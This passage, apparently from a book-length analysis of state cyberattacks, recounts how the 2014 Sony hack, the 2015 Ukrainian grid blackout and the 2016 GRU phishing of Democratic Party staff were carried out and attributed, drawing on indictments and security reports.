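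The theory has several gaps. A leaked inbox shows that an email arrived, but not that the recipient typed in a password. To get from an Apple account into Sony's network, the attackers would also have needed employees who used the same password at work, or some other way in. Criminals send fake Apple emails to many people, so finding some at Sony does not connect them with this attack. eWeek's *Sony Hackers Used Apple ID Phishing Scheme, Researchers Claim at RSA* reports that McClure said he had no definitive first-hand knowledge of what had happened.

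Shields's account of the Sony attack, three years later, does not mention Apple IDs. The email he describes is much better supported, because investigators had the recipient's hard drive and could match the program to connections from that person's account. Both accounts could still be true, since this group sent many kinds of lure and an administrator's password would have been useful in the part of the intrusion whose traces the wiping erased.

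### Doubts about North Korea

The FBI publicly blamed North Korea less than a month after the wiping began. It said it could not release all its evidence without exposing sensitive sources and methods, according to Tom's Guide's *North Korea Hacked Sony?*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Sony Pictures Entertainment* describes the attack as the first cyber incident that a US president formally condemned. The Christian Science Monitor's *Was North Korea behind the Sony hack?* (2014) found security experts divided over whether North Korea was responsible.

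Many doubters suspected an insider. The security researcher Marc Rogers thought the file paths and passwords written into the malware showed extensive knowledge of Sony's systems, according to TheWrap's *3 Reasons Security Experts Are Unconvinced North Korea Was Behind Sony Hack*. The security firm Norse took its own theory to the FBI. Benton Institute's *What If North Korea Wasn't Behind the Sony Hack?* describes Norse's suspicion that a technical employee of ten years, laid off in 2014, had worked with known hackers. CBS News' *Was FBI wrong on North Korea?* noted that Norse had no role in the official investigation.

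The computer names show that the attackers knew the network, but intruders inside it since late September could have learned the names there. Companies usually keep a central directory of their computers, which anyone with an administrator's password can copy. In *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier also doubted the insider theory, because an insider would not have needed so many hacking tools.

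He took the timing of the threats more seriously. The attackers had first asked for money and brought up the film only after journalists suggested a link with North Korea, so they might have been ordinary hackers who adopted the story because it amused them. Sean Sullivan of F-Secure made a similar point about the email of 21 November in Yahoo Tech's *North Korea Hacked Sony?*. The searches and lures described in the affidavit largely resolve this objection, which was reasonable in December 2014. The group had been studying the film and writing to people connected with it since 2 September. On 5 December someone used the hacked web server from the failed Facebook lures to send an executive at another entertainment company a link to stolen Sony data. The people interested in the film therefore very probably had Sony's files as well.

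Other experts questioned whether North Korea had enough bandwidth for the theft, according to BuzzFeed News' *These Cybersecurity Experts Still Don't Think North Korea Hacked Sony*. But the data did not have to pass through North Korea. Shields describes a group that worked partly from other Asian countries and used hacked computers around the world as relays.

Imitation was harder to rule out with the evidence available in 2014. A writer on the legal blog Lawfare, quoted by TheWrap, observed that another country could copy the known features of North Korean attacks. Similar code does little to rule out imitation, because programmers can share, sell or steal code. The records that investigators later obtained from email and social media companies are much harder to fake.

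### How reused accounts exposed the group

The operators usually hid behind relay servers and hacked computers, but they sometimes connected directly from North Korea. Shields traces much of their activity in 2014 and 2015 to four North Korean internet addresses. Few people there can use the open internet, and those few expect the authorities to watch them, so he thinks the government probably approved the activity.

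The attackers also used accounts for more than one purpose. The Gmail account used to register "Andoson David" received the test lures and served as the backup address for the "Watson Henny" Gmail account. It also shared a password-protected file with another Gmail account, which belonged to a group of programmers working for Chosun Expo, a company Shields calls a North Korean front. Park was one of those programmers and used several of the company's accounts under his own name. A manager had sent Park's CV and photograph to a client.

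In 2015 someone used the "Watson Henny" account to discuss commodity shipments to North Korea. Shields identifies him as a man who had described himself in another email as a former North Korean counsellor to Myanmar and Bangladesh. Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department announces charges against North Korean in 2014 Sony hack* (2018) reports that the prosecutor Tracy Wilkison drew attention to this shared use when she announced the charges. An imitator would have had to control connections inside North Korea and maintain linked accounts that went back to 2007, which is possible in principle but much harder than copying code.

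The link between North Korea and the successful phishing email is less direct. The sender registered the Hotmail account with a false postal address, which investigators also found on five other Microsoft accounts. The owner of one used it to open a Facebook page and logged in to that page from North Korea. Someone used another of the five accounts to register with an internet service from a US IP address that was also written into the program sent to Sony. Each connection is circumstantial, but together they are hard to explain as coincidences.

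The case against Park is narrower than the case against the group. Several people shared the accounts, and Shields does not say that Park wrote the email of 25 September or any particular piece of the software that wiped Sony's computers. Judging from experience and the scale of the work, he thinks the attack probably required a team, with different people writing software, translating, running the lures, exploring networks and analysing stolen data. The accounts do not show such a clear division of work. On 17 September, the user of "John Mogabe", one of the personas that posted the celebrity lure, was also researching hacking and software exploits.

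## The blackout in Ukraine in December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders switched off the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They used the control systems of three regional electricity distributors, Prykarpattyaoblenergo, Kyivoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that the blackout lasted less than six hours in most places. In *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), SANS, which trains security staff, and E-ISAC, which passes warnings between North American electricity companies, describe these as the first publicly acknowledged cyber attacks to cause power outages.

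Investigators think the operation began months earlier with emails to the distributors' staff. The emails carried Office documents containing malicious code, and as in the Sony attack, the recipients had to let the code run. The emails reached only office computers. To get from there to the equipment that switches the power, the intruders needed passwords, a way into a separate network and a good knowledge of how each company ran its substations.

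### The emails

In *BlackEnergy*, Cherepanov and Lipovsky (2016) describe several rounds of emails from the same group. Both worked for ESET, a Slovak antivirus company that had found similar malware at two Ukrainian electricity companies it served, according to Fortune (2016). In May 2014 the group posed as Ukraine's Ministry of Industrial Policy and told recipients, some of them at energy companies, to change their passwords if they appeared on an attached list. The attachment was actually the BlackEnergy implant. In August the group sent a PowerPoint file about blood donation that exploited a zero-day vulnerability in Windows.

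The emails sent in February 2015 and the presentation attached to them contained nothing malicious. Each email linked to an image on a remote server, with a file name unique to the recipient, so the senders could see who had opened the message. Cherepanov and Lipovsky guess that the group wanted to find out how many people read such emails and how many opened the attachments.

Over the following months the group sent Word and Excel attachments that did contain malicious code. They used macros, small programs that run inside an Office document, and a message urged the recipient to enable them. Sobczak and Behr report that one subject line was "Mobilization", at a time when Ukrainian forces were fighting pro-Russian rebels in the east. SANS and E-ISAC found no exploit code in this attack. The group had used a zero-day only the previous summer, so it may have switched to macros because they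 worked well enough.

Accounts differ on who received the emails. Sobczak and Behr write that they arrived in large numbers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), an indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers, alleges that the group emailed IT staff and system administrators, whose passwords give access to more of a network than a clerk's. Both accounts may be right, since Cherepanov and Lipovsky had seen the group email many employees at some organisations and a selected few at others.

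### From office computers to the control network

BlackEnergy began as criminal software of Russian origin, first seen in 2007 and sold on underground forums. Its source code later leaked. A version from 2013 could run without administrator rights, which suited it to the computers of ordinary office staff. The plug-ins the group used in 2015 recorded keystrokes, took screenshots, stole saved passwords and mapped the network. One also read the computer's log of startups and shutdowns, which showed the intruders what hours an employee worked.

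Cherepanov and Lipovsky recovered some of these plug-ins from computers at Ukrainian energy companies. They expected to find some that could attack industrial control systems but found none, and most of the plug-ins dated from 2013 and 2014.

SANS and E-ISAC think the intruders used the implant mainly to get started. They stole passwords, spread through the office network and targeted the directory that controls who may log in to what. They could then pass as authorised users and probably stopped relying on the first infected computers.

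Dispatchers manage electricity distribution from a control network that is separate from the office network. Its software, known as SCADA, shows them the state of distant substations and lets them open and close circuit breakers, the switches that cut or restore the current. Employees could reach the control network from the office network through a VPN, an encrypted connection that apparently required only a username and password, so an intruder with an employee's login could reach it too.

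The companies had chances to notice the intruders. On 7 March 2016, ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems, issued a restricted update titled *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. It describes a case in which the intruders began by creating new accounts and giving them privileges. ICS-CERT thinks that monitoring accounts would have alerted administrators to this weeks before the attack. US officials interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations that intruders had entered. Only one of the six monitored its control network as ICS-CERT recommends, and it was not one of the three that lost power. A single organisation is too few to show that monitoring was the reason.

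### Learning three control systems

A stolen password could give the intruders access to a dispatcher's controls, but they still had to know how to use them. Each of the three companies managed its network with a different system. SANS and E-ISAC conclude that the intruders learned to operate all three, and that they used the normal controls and exploited no flaws in the software. Equipment suppliers had published some useful details online, including the makes and versions of devices in the substations. The intruders would have had to learn the rest from inside the networks, which they seem to have had access to for more than six months.

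They also prepared malicious firmware (the software built into a device) to disable the converters that pass commands from the control network to substation equipment. SANS and E-ISAC have high confidence that the intruders tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

The two organisations judged that the group's greatest strength was its long reconnaissance and its ability to coordinate an attack on several sites, rather than its tools or technical expertise. They inferred this mostly from the result, because an attack that worked on three different systems within half an hour was very unlikely to be improvised. Investigators have published little direct evidence of how the intruders studied the equipment.

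The intruders may not have set out to cause a blackout. They sent similar emails to many Ukrainian organisations, and SANS and E-ISAC could not tell whether the group planned the blackout before sending them or after getting into electricity companies. If the plan came later, the group could have written the emails without knowing about power systems and begun studying the equipment once it knew which companies it had got into.

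### The afternoon of 23 December

In several cases, one of the intruders' first steps was to sabotage the backup power. The companies had battery units to keep their computers running during a power cut, and the intruders could manage these units over the network. At one company, half an hour before they operated any breakers, they scheduled the main data centre to shut down several hours later. At another, the loss of backup power disabled the internal telephone server and cut off contact with regional offices and substations.

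The outages began at about 3:30 p.m. The intruders opened most of the breakers by taking over dispatchers' workstations with remote-access programs that the companies had installed for their own use. The dispatchers could not use their keyboards or mice, and they watched the cursor move across the screen as substations went offline. The intruders opened other breakers from their own computers, sending commands through the VPN with the same kind of software the dispatchers used. In one case known to ESET, a remote-access program's log showed connections to a dispatcher's computer at the time of the outage.

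SANS and E-ISAC counted at least 27 disconnected substations and suspected the true number was higher. ICS-CERT put it at more than 50. Company staff told the US investigators that several people were operating the breakers remotely. The timing is consistent with this, since the attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other. No public account gives the number of people involved.

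The intruders then made it harder to restore the power. They changed passwords so employees could not log back in, and loaded the false firmware onto converters at the substations. Even with a working computer, a dispatcher could no longer send commands through those converters, which the manufacturer could not repair. Near the end, the intruders ran KillDisk, a program that deleted files and logs and left computers unable to start.

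They also flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls. SANS and E-ISAC think the main purpose was to frustrate customers who wanted to report the outage or find out what was happening. This part required little skill. Cherepanov and Lipovsky found people on underground forums offering such floods for $50 a day.

SANS and E-ISAC stress that neither BlackEnergy nor KillDisk could have caused the outage, which attackers caused by using the companies' own controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release accompanying the indictment, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), nevertheless names KillDisk among the programs that "caused blackouts in Ukraine". The indictment itself is more accurate and places KillDisk at the end of the attacks.

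The distributors restored power by switching to manual operation. ICS-CERT credits the quick recovery to their experience with running the network manually, and warns that American companies depend more on automation. Temperatures well above normal for December in parts of Ukraine also helped. But the companies could not trust their control networks, and according to Sobczak and Behr, those hit hardest operated manually for months.

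### How firmly the evidence ties the emails to the outage

The US government was cautious at first about linking the BlackEnergy malware to the blackout. Its public alert of 25 February 2016, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), was based on the interviews at the six organisations, and the investigators had not been able to review the technical evidence independently. All three distributors reported finding BlackEnergy, which had reportedly arrived in spear-phishing emails. The investigators suspected that the intruders had used it to get passwords, but said they did not know whether it had played any part in the attack.

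ICS-CERT's restricted update of 7 March is not quite consistent about whether the emails were connected to the outage. In one passage it calls a connection "probable", though unconfirmed by technical evidence, and in another it calls the connection unclear. It also says that the intruders obtained the passwords by unknown means.

Eleven days later, SANS and E-ISAC went further, listing spear phishing as the way into the office networks and the theft of passwords as the next step. SANS's analysts had seen some of the technical data, including material that was not public, so their view is stronger evidence than one based on press reports. They still write that the intrusions "appear" to have come from the wider email campaign of spring 2015.

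Cherepanov and Lipovsky, who had examined the malware, wrote later in 2016 that the group had "definitely" used BlackEnergy to prepare the attacks. The 2020 indictment stated without qualification that the emails had given the intruders access to all three companies, but no court has tested this allegation. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025) says only that phishing "likely" provided the initial access. It dates the first emails to May 2014, while the indictment's account of them starts in late spring 2015, so the two may not refer to the same messages.

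No public record connects a password stolen from an infected office computer with a login to a control network. BlackEnergy was found at all three distributors, but the group had also infected organisations that suffered no blackout, which weakens this evidence. Cherepanov and Lipovsky also cite a report by the Ukrainian security company CyS Centrum that the group had entered one company's network through a web server. However, the group's emails installed a password-stealing tool at companies where intruders later used stolen passwords. The emails are therefore the most likely way in, although outsiders cannot rule out another.

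The uncertainty matters less for the outage itself. According to CISA's alert, any remote access program could have served the same purpose as BlackEnergy. If the intruders had entered the office networks through a web server, they would still have had to cross to the control networks and learn to use the dispatchers' systems.

### The charges against Unit 74455

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, blamed Russia soon after the outage. SANS and E-ISAC deliberately left attribution out of their analysis. Most of the dozens of experts whom Sobczak and Behr contacted suspected a state-sponsored group with expertise in control systems, and Russia was the usual candidate. Saboteurs had recently cut electricity to Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014, so revenge was a plausible motive. However, Russian businessmen owned majority stakes in two of the three distributors.

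The public technical evidence was less conclusive. Investigators traced the flood of phone calls to Russia, but anyone could have hired a service there. Several groups probably had BlackEnergy, and Cherepanov and Lipovsky wrote that they knew little about the people behind the recent attacks.

On 15 October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Prosecutors also accuse the unit, which security researchers call Sandworm, of helping to release stolen Democratic Party emails in 2016. The indictment describes the attack on the distributors in a few sentences and, unlike the affidavit in the Sony case, does not set out the evidence. In July 2021 CISA updated its 2016 alert to state that the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

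Russia rejects the charges. President Vladimir Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called them "rampant Russophobia", according to NDTV, and SecurityWeek quotes him as saying that Russia's security services had never undertaken any hacker attacks. The Russian state news outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Embassy Says Hacking Accusations Coming From US* (2020) that the Russian embassy in Washington also denied the accusations. None of the three statements addresses the specific allegations about the power grid.

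The indictment suggests how the unit may have divided its work. It alleges that Anatoliy Kovalev sent spear-phishing emails in several campaigns and that Artem Ochichenko made malicious attachments and sent them. Three other officers allegedly wrote destructive software. The sixth, Sergey Detistov, is accused of writing software and preparing the servers for a phishing campaign, so the officers did not always keep to one kind of work. These descriptions mostly concern operations after 2015. The indictment does not identify which officer emailed the electricity distributors or who opened the breakers.

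### Later attacks on energy companies

On 20 January 2016, ESET found a new round of emails to Ukrainian energy companies, sent from a server the group had used before. The sender posed as Ukrenergo, the national power company. Vlad Styran, who tests companies' defences, told Sobczak and Behr that the email was "perfect". He thought its author had either worked hard on it or been helped by someone who knew how Ukrenergo wrote. No known outage followed. The companies were on their guard by then, as AMC's staff had been after the attack on Sony, and the attackers would have needed months of undisturbed access as well as a convincing email.

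Attackers have sent malicious email to energy companies on a much larger scale without knowing how to run a substation. E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* reports charges that hackers took over a Michigan construction company and used it to email more than 3,300 accounts at over 500 companies, many of them in energy.

US prosecutors accuse Unit 74455 of causing a second blackout, on 17 December 2016, by attacking a Ukrainian transmission company. Kyiv lost power for about an hour. The intruders of 2015 had operated the breakers manually through the dispatchers' screens, but the 2016 attack used Industroyer, a program built to control switches and breakers in substations. Its developers had to know in advance how the equipment took commands. The indictment does not say how the intruders first got into the company's network, only that they had been there since about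 April 2016.

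## The phishing of Democratic Party staff in 2016

In the spring of 2016, hackers used fake login pages to steal passwords from people working for the US Democratic Party. They used one password to copy the emails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. They used others to enter the networks of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which supports the party's candidates for the House of Representatives, and the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's governing body. Tens of thousands of the stolen emails and documents became public before the election that November.

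The US government blames the phishing on the GRU, the Russian agency it also accuses of causing the Ukrainian blackouts. Russia denies interfering in the election. The most detailed account is *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), an indictment filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in which a grand jury charged twelve GRU officers. The charges have not gone to trial. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who brought them, covered the same events in a 2019 report, which the U.S. Department of Justice published with many passages blacked out. It often cites the indictment, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

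### The emails to the Clinton campaign

The hackers sent the first 29 emails on 10 March, and nearly all bounced. According to Associated Press' *How Russia Hacked The Clinton Campaign*, they had written to people who worked for Clinton in 2008, mostly at addresses that no longer existed. One email reached a woman who had rejoined Clinton's staff for 2016, and someone clicked several times on the links sent to her. The hackers may have got into her account and copied her contacts, because after a second round on 11 March they began writing to senior officials at addresses the campaign had never made public.

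The emails imitated security messages from Google, which ran the campaign's email. According to SecureWorks' *Threat Group 4127 Targets Hillary Clinton Presidential Campaign* (2016), each link led through the link-shortening service Bitly to a copy of Google's login page. The link also contained the recipient's encoded email address, so the page opened with the address already filled in.

The campaign had prepared for phishing. Work accounts required a second passcode, staff went through phishing drills, and the system deleted most messages after 30 days. After repeated attempts on the work accounts, the hackers targeted the staff's personal Gmail accounts. Some of these had no second login step, according to the Associated Press' *Russia's hackers took only a week to pry into Clinton camp*. The 30-day rule did not cover personal accounts, and Podesta's held about ten years of email.

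### The alert in Podesta's inbox

On 19 March, at 11:28 Moscow time, the hackers created a link for Podesta. The email reached him six minutes later, at 4:34 on a Saturday morning in Washington. It claimed that someone in Ukraine had just tried to sign in with his password, gave the time and internet address of the attempt, and told him to change the password immediately. The only personal details in the text were Podesta's first name and his email address. Prosecutors allege that Aleksey Lukashev, a senior lieutenant in the GRU, and his colleagues wrote and sent the email.

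Several aides could read Podesta's account, and one of them noticed the alert, according to a New York Times passage quoted in emptywheel's *The NYT's Legitimate Email Detail*. Podesta's chief of staff, Sara Latham, forwarded it to Charles Delavan, who worked on the campaign's IT team. Delavan replied, "This is a legitimate email." He added that Podesta needed to change his password immediately and turn on two-factor authentication, and gave a link for doing both.

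Delavan later told The New York Times that he had recognised the phishing attempt and had meant to type "illegitimate". Slate's *An Interview With Charles Delavan, the IT Guy* (2016) points out that he had written "a" rather than "an", and that his reply repeated the false alert's instruction almost word for word. Delavan told Slate that the newspaper had the wording wrong and that he had left out "not". He said he had used that phrase in similar messages to other staff, but those messages no longer existed. His interviewer was still unsure whether to believe him.

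The argument over the typo has drawn attention away from the link in his reply, which led to Google's real security page. If Podesta's staff had used it, they could have changed the password safely. Instead, someone apparently clicked the link in the original email. Bitly recorded two clicks on that link. According to SC Magazine's *Russia behind Podesta hack*, SecureWorks could not say who had clicked or whether anyone had then entered a password. The indictment does not name the person either.

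Two days later, on 21 March, Lukashev, fellow officer Ivan Yermakov and others allegedly copied the account's contents, more than 50,000 emails. They did not need to install malware or move to another machine, since everything they took was in the account. The newest Podesta email that WikiLeaks published is also from 21 March, which is consistent with the emails having been copied all at once.

### Links sent and links clicked

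The hackers had left a Bitly setting open, which let SecureWorks see the links they created, the addresses they were aiming at and the number of clicks. The firm published these figures for mid-March to mid-May 2016:

| Accounts | Addresses targeted | Links created | Links clicked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton campaign work accounts | 108 | 213 | 20 (9%) |
| DNC work accounts | 9 | 16 | 4 (25%) |
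| Personal Gmail accounts of people in US politics | 26 | 150 | 40 (27%) |

The hackers created about two phishing links for each campaign address and nearly six for each personal one. They kept trying the people they particularly wanted to hack. Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2017) that they targeted Clinton's adviser Jake Sullivan at least 14 times, with a new link each time.

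People clicked much less often than in the same group's 2015 campaign, when recipients opened 59% of 4,396 links, according to Softpedia's *Campaign took place between March and September 2015*. The Clinton campaign's training may have helped. But some addresses were dead and Google may have filtered other messages, so the figures do not measure how wary the staff were.

Rid counted 36 clicks by Clinton staff and estimated that one click in seven led to a breached account, which would make about five accounts. That is a small number for 213 links, but each attempt took little effort and one good account was enough. According to the indictment, the intruders targeted over 300 people, including staff of the DCCC and DNC. The RSA intruders, by contrast, had a zero-day and wrote to a handful of employees.

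SecureWorks could see only the Bitly links, and the fake pages worked on people who used Google's email. The Republican National Committee and Donald Trump's campaign used other providers, so their absence from the list does not show that the hackers ignored them. The website DCLeaks, which prosecutors say the GRU ran, later published about 300 Republican emails from 2015.

### From the DCCC into the DNC

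SecureWorks suspected in June 2016 that phishing emails to DNC staff had let the hackers into the DNC's network, though it had no evidence of a connection. The indictment describes a less direct route, beginning with a DCCC employee who received a phishing email on 6 April, clicked the link and entered her password. The same day, the hackers emailed more than thirty Clinton campaign staff from an account whose name differed by one letter from a real colleague's, with a link that appeared to lead to a spreadsheet of Clinton's favourability ratings. It is not publicly known whether the DCCC employee received the same message.

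The intruders used her password to enter the DCCC's network on 12 April. They installed X-Agent, a GRU implant that records keystrokes and takes screenshots, on at least ten computers. On 14 April they watched the same employee's machine over eight hours as she worked on fundraising and wrote to colleagues, and they recorded the passwords she typed. Mueller's report adds that they stole the logins of IT administrators with unrestricted access and got into about 29 DCCC computers in all.

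The DNC had its own network, but a few DCCC employees could reach some of its databases through a VPN, the kind of connection that had let intruders into the Ukrainian control networks. On 18 April, six days after entering the DCCC network, the intruders used X-Agent to capture one of these employees' logins and entered the DNC network with it. By June they had access to about 33 DNC computers. They wanted documents, which they could find on ordinary office computers, so they did not have to learn any unusual equipment as the intruders in Ukraine had.

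GRU hackers searched one DCCC machine for "hillary", "cruz" and "trump" and copied a folder on the congressional investigations into the Benghazi attack. They took research on political opponents from the DNC. They compressed the files with a publicly available program and moved them out through X-Tunnel, a GRU tool that opened an encrypted connection to a computer they had leased in Illinois. Mueller's report estimates that they took over 70 gigabytes from the DCCC's file server. They also copied thousands of emails from the DNC's mail server between 25 May and 1 June.

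On 15 March, four weeks before anyone used the DCCC employee's password, Yermakov allegedly looked up the devices connected to the DNC's network. Mueller concluded from such research that the DCCC and DNC intrusions were "not crimes of opportunity".

X-Agent and the servers behind it were the most elaborate part of the operation. The implants sent data through "middle servers" to a control panel on a leased computer in Arizona, so anyone who examined an infected machine would find only the middle server's address. But the intruders used real passwords to enter and move around the two party networks, and the indictment mentions no exploit against either.

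### Keeping access after discovery

In the spring, the DCCC and DNC discovered the intrusion and hired the security company CrowdStrike. The intruders noticed, and on 31 May Yermakov allegedly looked up what CrowdStrike had published about X-Agent and X-Tunnel. The next day, the group tried to erase its traces from the DCCC's network with CCleaner, an ordinary clean-up program.

On 10 June the DNC called about 100 employees to a meeting and told them to hand in their laptops at once, according to the Associated Press. CrowdStrike finished its work two days later, and on 14 June the DNC announced the break-in. The intruders responded by registering actblues.com, which closely resembled a fundraising site's address. They used a stolen DCCC login to alter the committee's website so that it sent visitors to actblues.com. On 20 June they spent more than seven hours trying to reconnect to X-Agent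 at the DCCC, without success. They also tried old passwords.

CrowdStrike missed a Linux version of X-Agent, which stayed on the DNC's network until about October. It is not known whether or how the intruders used it in those months.

In September they also got into DNC computers, hosted by a cloud-computing provider, that held test versions of the party's data-analysis software. They used the provider's backup function to make complete copies, called snapshots, and transferred these to accounts they had opened with the same provider. Mueller's report puts the amount at about 300 gigabytes. The theft required no malicious program, and a transfer between two customers of one provider can look like routine administration. Neither document makes clear how they got into the cloud account.

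On 27 July Trump publicly invited Russia to find 30,000 missing Clinton emails. Within about five hours, according to Mueller's report, GRU officers sent more malicious links, this time to fifteen addresses at a domain used by Clinton's personal office, which they were not known to have targeted before. The addresses were not public, and Mueller's team could not work out how the officers got them.

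### The intruders who were already there

Another group had been inside the DNC's network since the summer of 2015. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security said in a joint report that two Russian intelligence groups had entered a US political party's systems separately. They called the earlier one APT29 and the one that arrived in spring 2016 APT28. APT28, widely known as Fancy Bear, is the group SecureWorks calls Threat Group 4127. US officials tied APT28 to the GRU and thought at the time that APT29 might belong to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to Inquirer's *'Grizzly Steppe'*.

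APT29 also got in by phishing. According to the joint report quoted in Dark Reading's *FBI, DHS Report Implicates Cozy Bear, Fancy Bear In Election-Related Hacks*, the group sent emails with a malicious link to more than 1,000 recipients, including people in the US government. The 2018 indictment does not cover this intrusion.

The long delay that critics blame on the DNC and the FBI mostly concerns APT29. The New York Times' *The Perfect Weapon* (2016) reports that the FBI's low-key warnings left hackers free to roam the DNC's network for nearly seven months before the DNC's leaders learned of them. A bipartisan Senate report later called the FBI's dealings with the DNC flawed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate report details ‘counterintelligence threat’ posed by Russian influence campaign*. The GRU's hackers had much less time, as they entered on 18 April and the DNC's chief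 executive got an urgent call about a serious breach within a few weeks.

### Publishing the stolen emails

The GRU went beyond ordinary espionage by publishing the emails it stole. Prosecutors say it was planning to do so by 19 April, the day after it entered the DNC's network, when it registered the domain dcleaks.com. The site opened on 8 June, billed as the work of "American hacktivists". On 15 June, the day after the DNC announced the break-in, a blogger calling himself Guccifer 2.0 and claiming to be a lone Romanian hacker began posting DNC documents.

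WikiLeaks wrote to Guccifer 2.0 a week later and asked for new material, promising "a much higher impact than what you are doing". On 22 July, three days before the Democratic convention, it published more than 20,000 emails and other documents from the DNC. The party's chairwoman resigned. On 7 October WikiLeaks began releasing Podesta's emails, and it published 33 batches by the day before the vote. The Associated Press alone had as many as 30 journalists reading them at times.

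The publishers' choices of what to release and when did more to create the scandal than any technical step. The intruders did almost nothing technical after they had Podesta's password. They also relied on outsiders to spread the documents, which their persona Guccifer 2.0 offered to reporters, a congressional candidate and a Florida political blogger. The intruders' personas had a smaller audience than WikiLeaks.

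### The GRU's organisation chart

Shields could only infer that the Sony intruders divided the work among themselves, based on its scale and their shared accounts. The 2018 indictment lists names, ranks and departments, and is the clearest public record of how a state may organise such an operation.

| Part of the GRU | Officers charged | Alleged work |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 26165, under Viktor Netyksho: Boris Antonov's department | Antonov, Dmitriy Badin, Ivan Yermakov, Aleksey Lukashev | Phishing emails and "other computer intrusion activity" |
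| Unit 26165, under Netyksho: Sergey Morgachev's department | Morgachev, Nikolay Kozachek, Pavel Yershov, Artem Malyshev | Developing, testing and monitoring X-Agent |
| Unit 74455, under Aleksandr Osadchuk | Osadchuk, Aleksey Potemkin, Anatoliy Kovalev | Helping to publish and promote the documents, running servers and social media accounts, and hacking election bodies |

A Senate committee described a similar split between gaining access and publishing, according to The CyberWire. Lukashev's alleged role was the closest to pure deception. Prosecutors accuse him of sending the phishing emails and disguising their links, but also of helping to steal the email accounts they gave access to. Prosecutors do not name any of the four officers in Morgachev's department as a sender of phishing emails.

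Yermakov worked in Antonov's department with Lukashev. He allegedly researched the DNC's and DCCC's networks, helped break into at least two personal email accounts, took part in the theft from the DNC's mail server and checked what CrowdStrike knew. On 28 March, three days after Lukashev had written to two of the phishing targets, Yermakov looked them up on social media. By then the group had the password of one of them, so he may have been finding out who owned the account rather than preparing a lure.

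During the mail theft he also looked up commands for managing the Microsoft software that ran the DNC's mail server. The searches suggest that the group did not need a specialist in that system for one of its most damaging thefts, and that a capable general operator could learn the details as he went. They do not show that he was a beginner, since experienced administrators routinely look up commands too.

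Officers in the other departments also did more than one kind of work. Kozachek and Malyshev, whose department made X-Agent, allegedly logged in to the control panel and watched what DCCC employees did on their computers. Unit 26165 registered dcleaks.com, according to Mueller's report, although Unit 74455 helped run the leaks. The same email account was used to rent a server and to open the link-shortening account that Lukashev used against Podesta. Kovalev, of Unit 74455, allegedly hacked a state election board and a supplier of voter-registration software, then helped send more than 100 phishing emails that imitated the supplier. The 2020 indictment over the Ukrainian blackouts also names him.

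The chart therefore separates toolmakers from tool users more clearly than it separates phishers from intruders. Antonov's department was responsible for both phishing and intrusion. The indictment also attributes some of the most important work, the first login at the DCCC and the move into the DNC, only to "the Conspirators", so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who sent the emails also did that work.

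### Objections to the attribution

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the claim that Russia had interfered "unfounded", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian hacker groups targeted email accounts around the world*. He said this in 2017, before prosecutors published the specific allegations.

The early technical evidence left room for doubt. In June 2016 SecureWorks had only moderate confidence that the group worked for Russia, though it later raised this to "highly likely" in *IRON TWILIGHT Supports Active Measures*. The Associated Press found that the hackers created nearly all their links between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Moscow time and took weekends off, though they made the link for Podesta on a Saturday. As in the RSA case, the hours prove little. The list of targets is better evidence because it included hundreds of people in Ukraine and many opponents of the Russian government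 inside Russia, and few countries other than Russia would want to read the mail of all these people.

The day after the indictment, Trump raised a different objection, asking "Where is the DNC Server, and why didn't the FBI take possession of it?", as WHYY's *The Russia investigations* (2018) reports. Investigators do not always need the physical machine, because a full copy of its disks preserves the same data. According to a partly redacted footnote in Mueller's report, the FBI later received material from the servers and copies of the relevant traffic logs. Much of the case also rests on records from outside the DNC, such as those of leased servers, email accounts and bitcoin payments. The group paid for dcleaks.com with bitcoin from an operation that also funded its phishing domains, including one that imitated Google's name.

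Guccifer 2.0's claim to be a lone Romanian hacker is hard to believe. On the afternoon of 15 June, someone logged in to a Moscow server that Unit 74455 managed and searched for English phrases including "some hundred sheets" and "worldwide known". About two hours after the last search, Guccifer 2.0 published his first post, which used several of them. He later gave a reporter the password to a hidden part of DCLeaks, so he and DCLeaks, supposedly separate leakers, were at least working closely together. Neither the indictment nor Mueller's report explains how investigators saw the searches, and outsiders cannot check them. WHYY took this kind of detail as a sign of how much US intelligence agencies could see.

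WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, suggested that Seth Rich, a DNC employee killed in July 2016, might have been a source, and reportedly told a congressman that the hack was an "inside job". Mueller's report rejects this, citing messages between WikiLeaks and the GRU's personas. On 14 July Guccifer 2.0 sent WikiLeaks an encrypted file with instructions for reaching an archive of DNC documents. WikiLeaks confirmed on 18 July that it had the archive and published the emails four days later. A leaker inside the DNC would also not explain the theft from Podesta's personal account.

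Mueller's team could not recover every message between the GRU and WikiLeaks, and it could not rule out that visitors had carried some of the documents to WikiLeaks in the summer of 2016. Even if they had, that would not clear the GRU of stealing them.

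## North Korea's thefts from Bangladesh Bank in 2016 and Bybit in 2025

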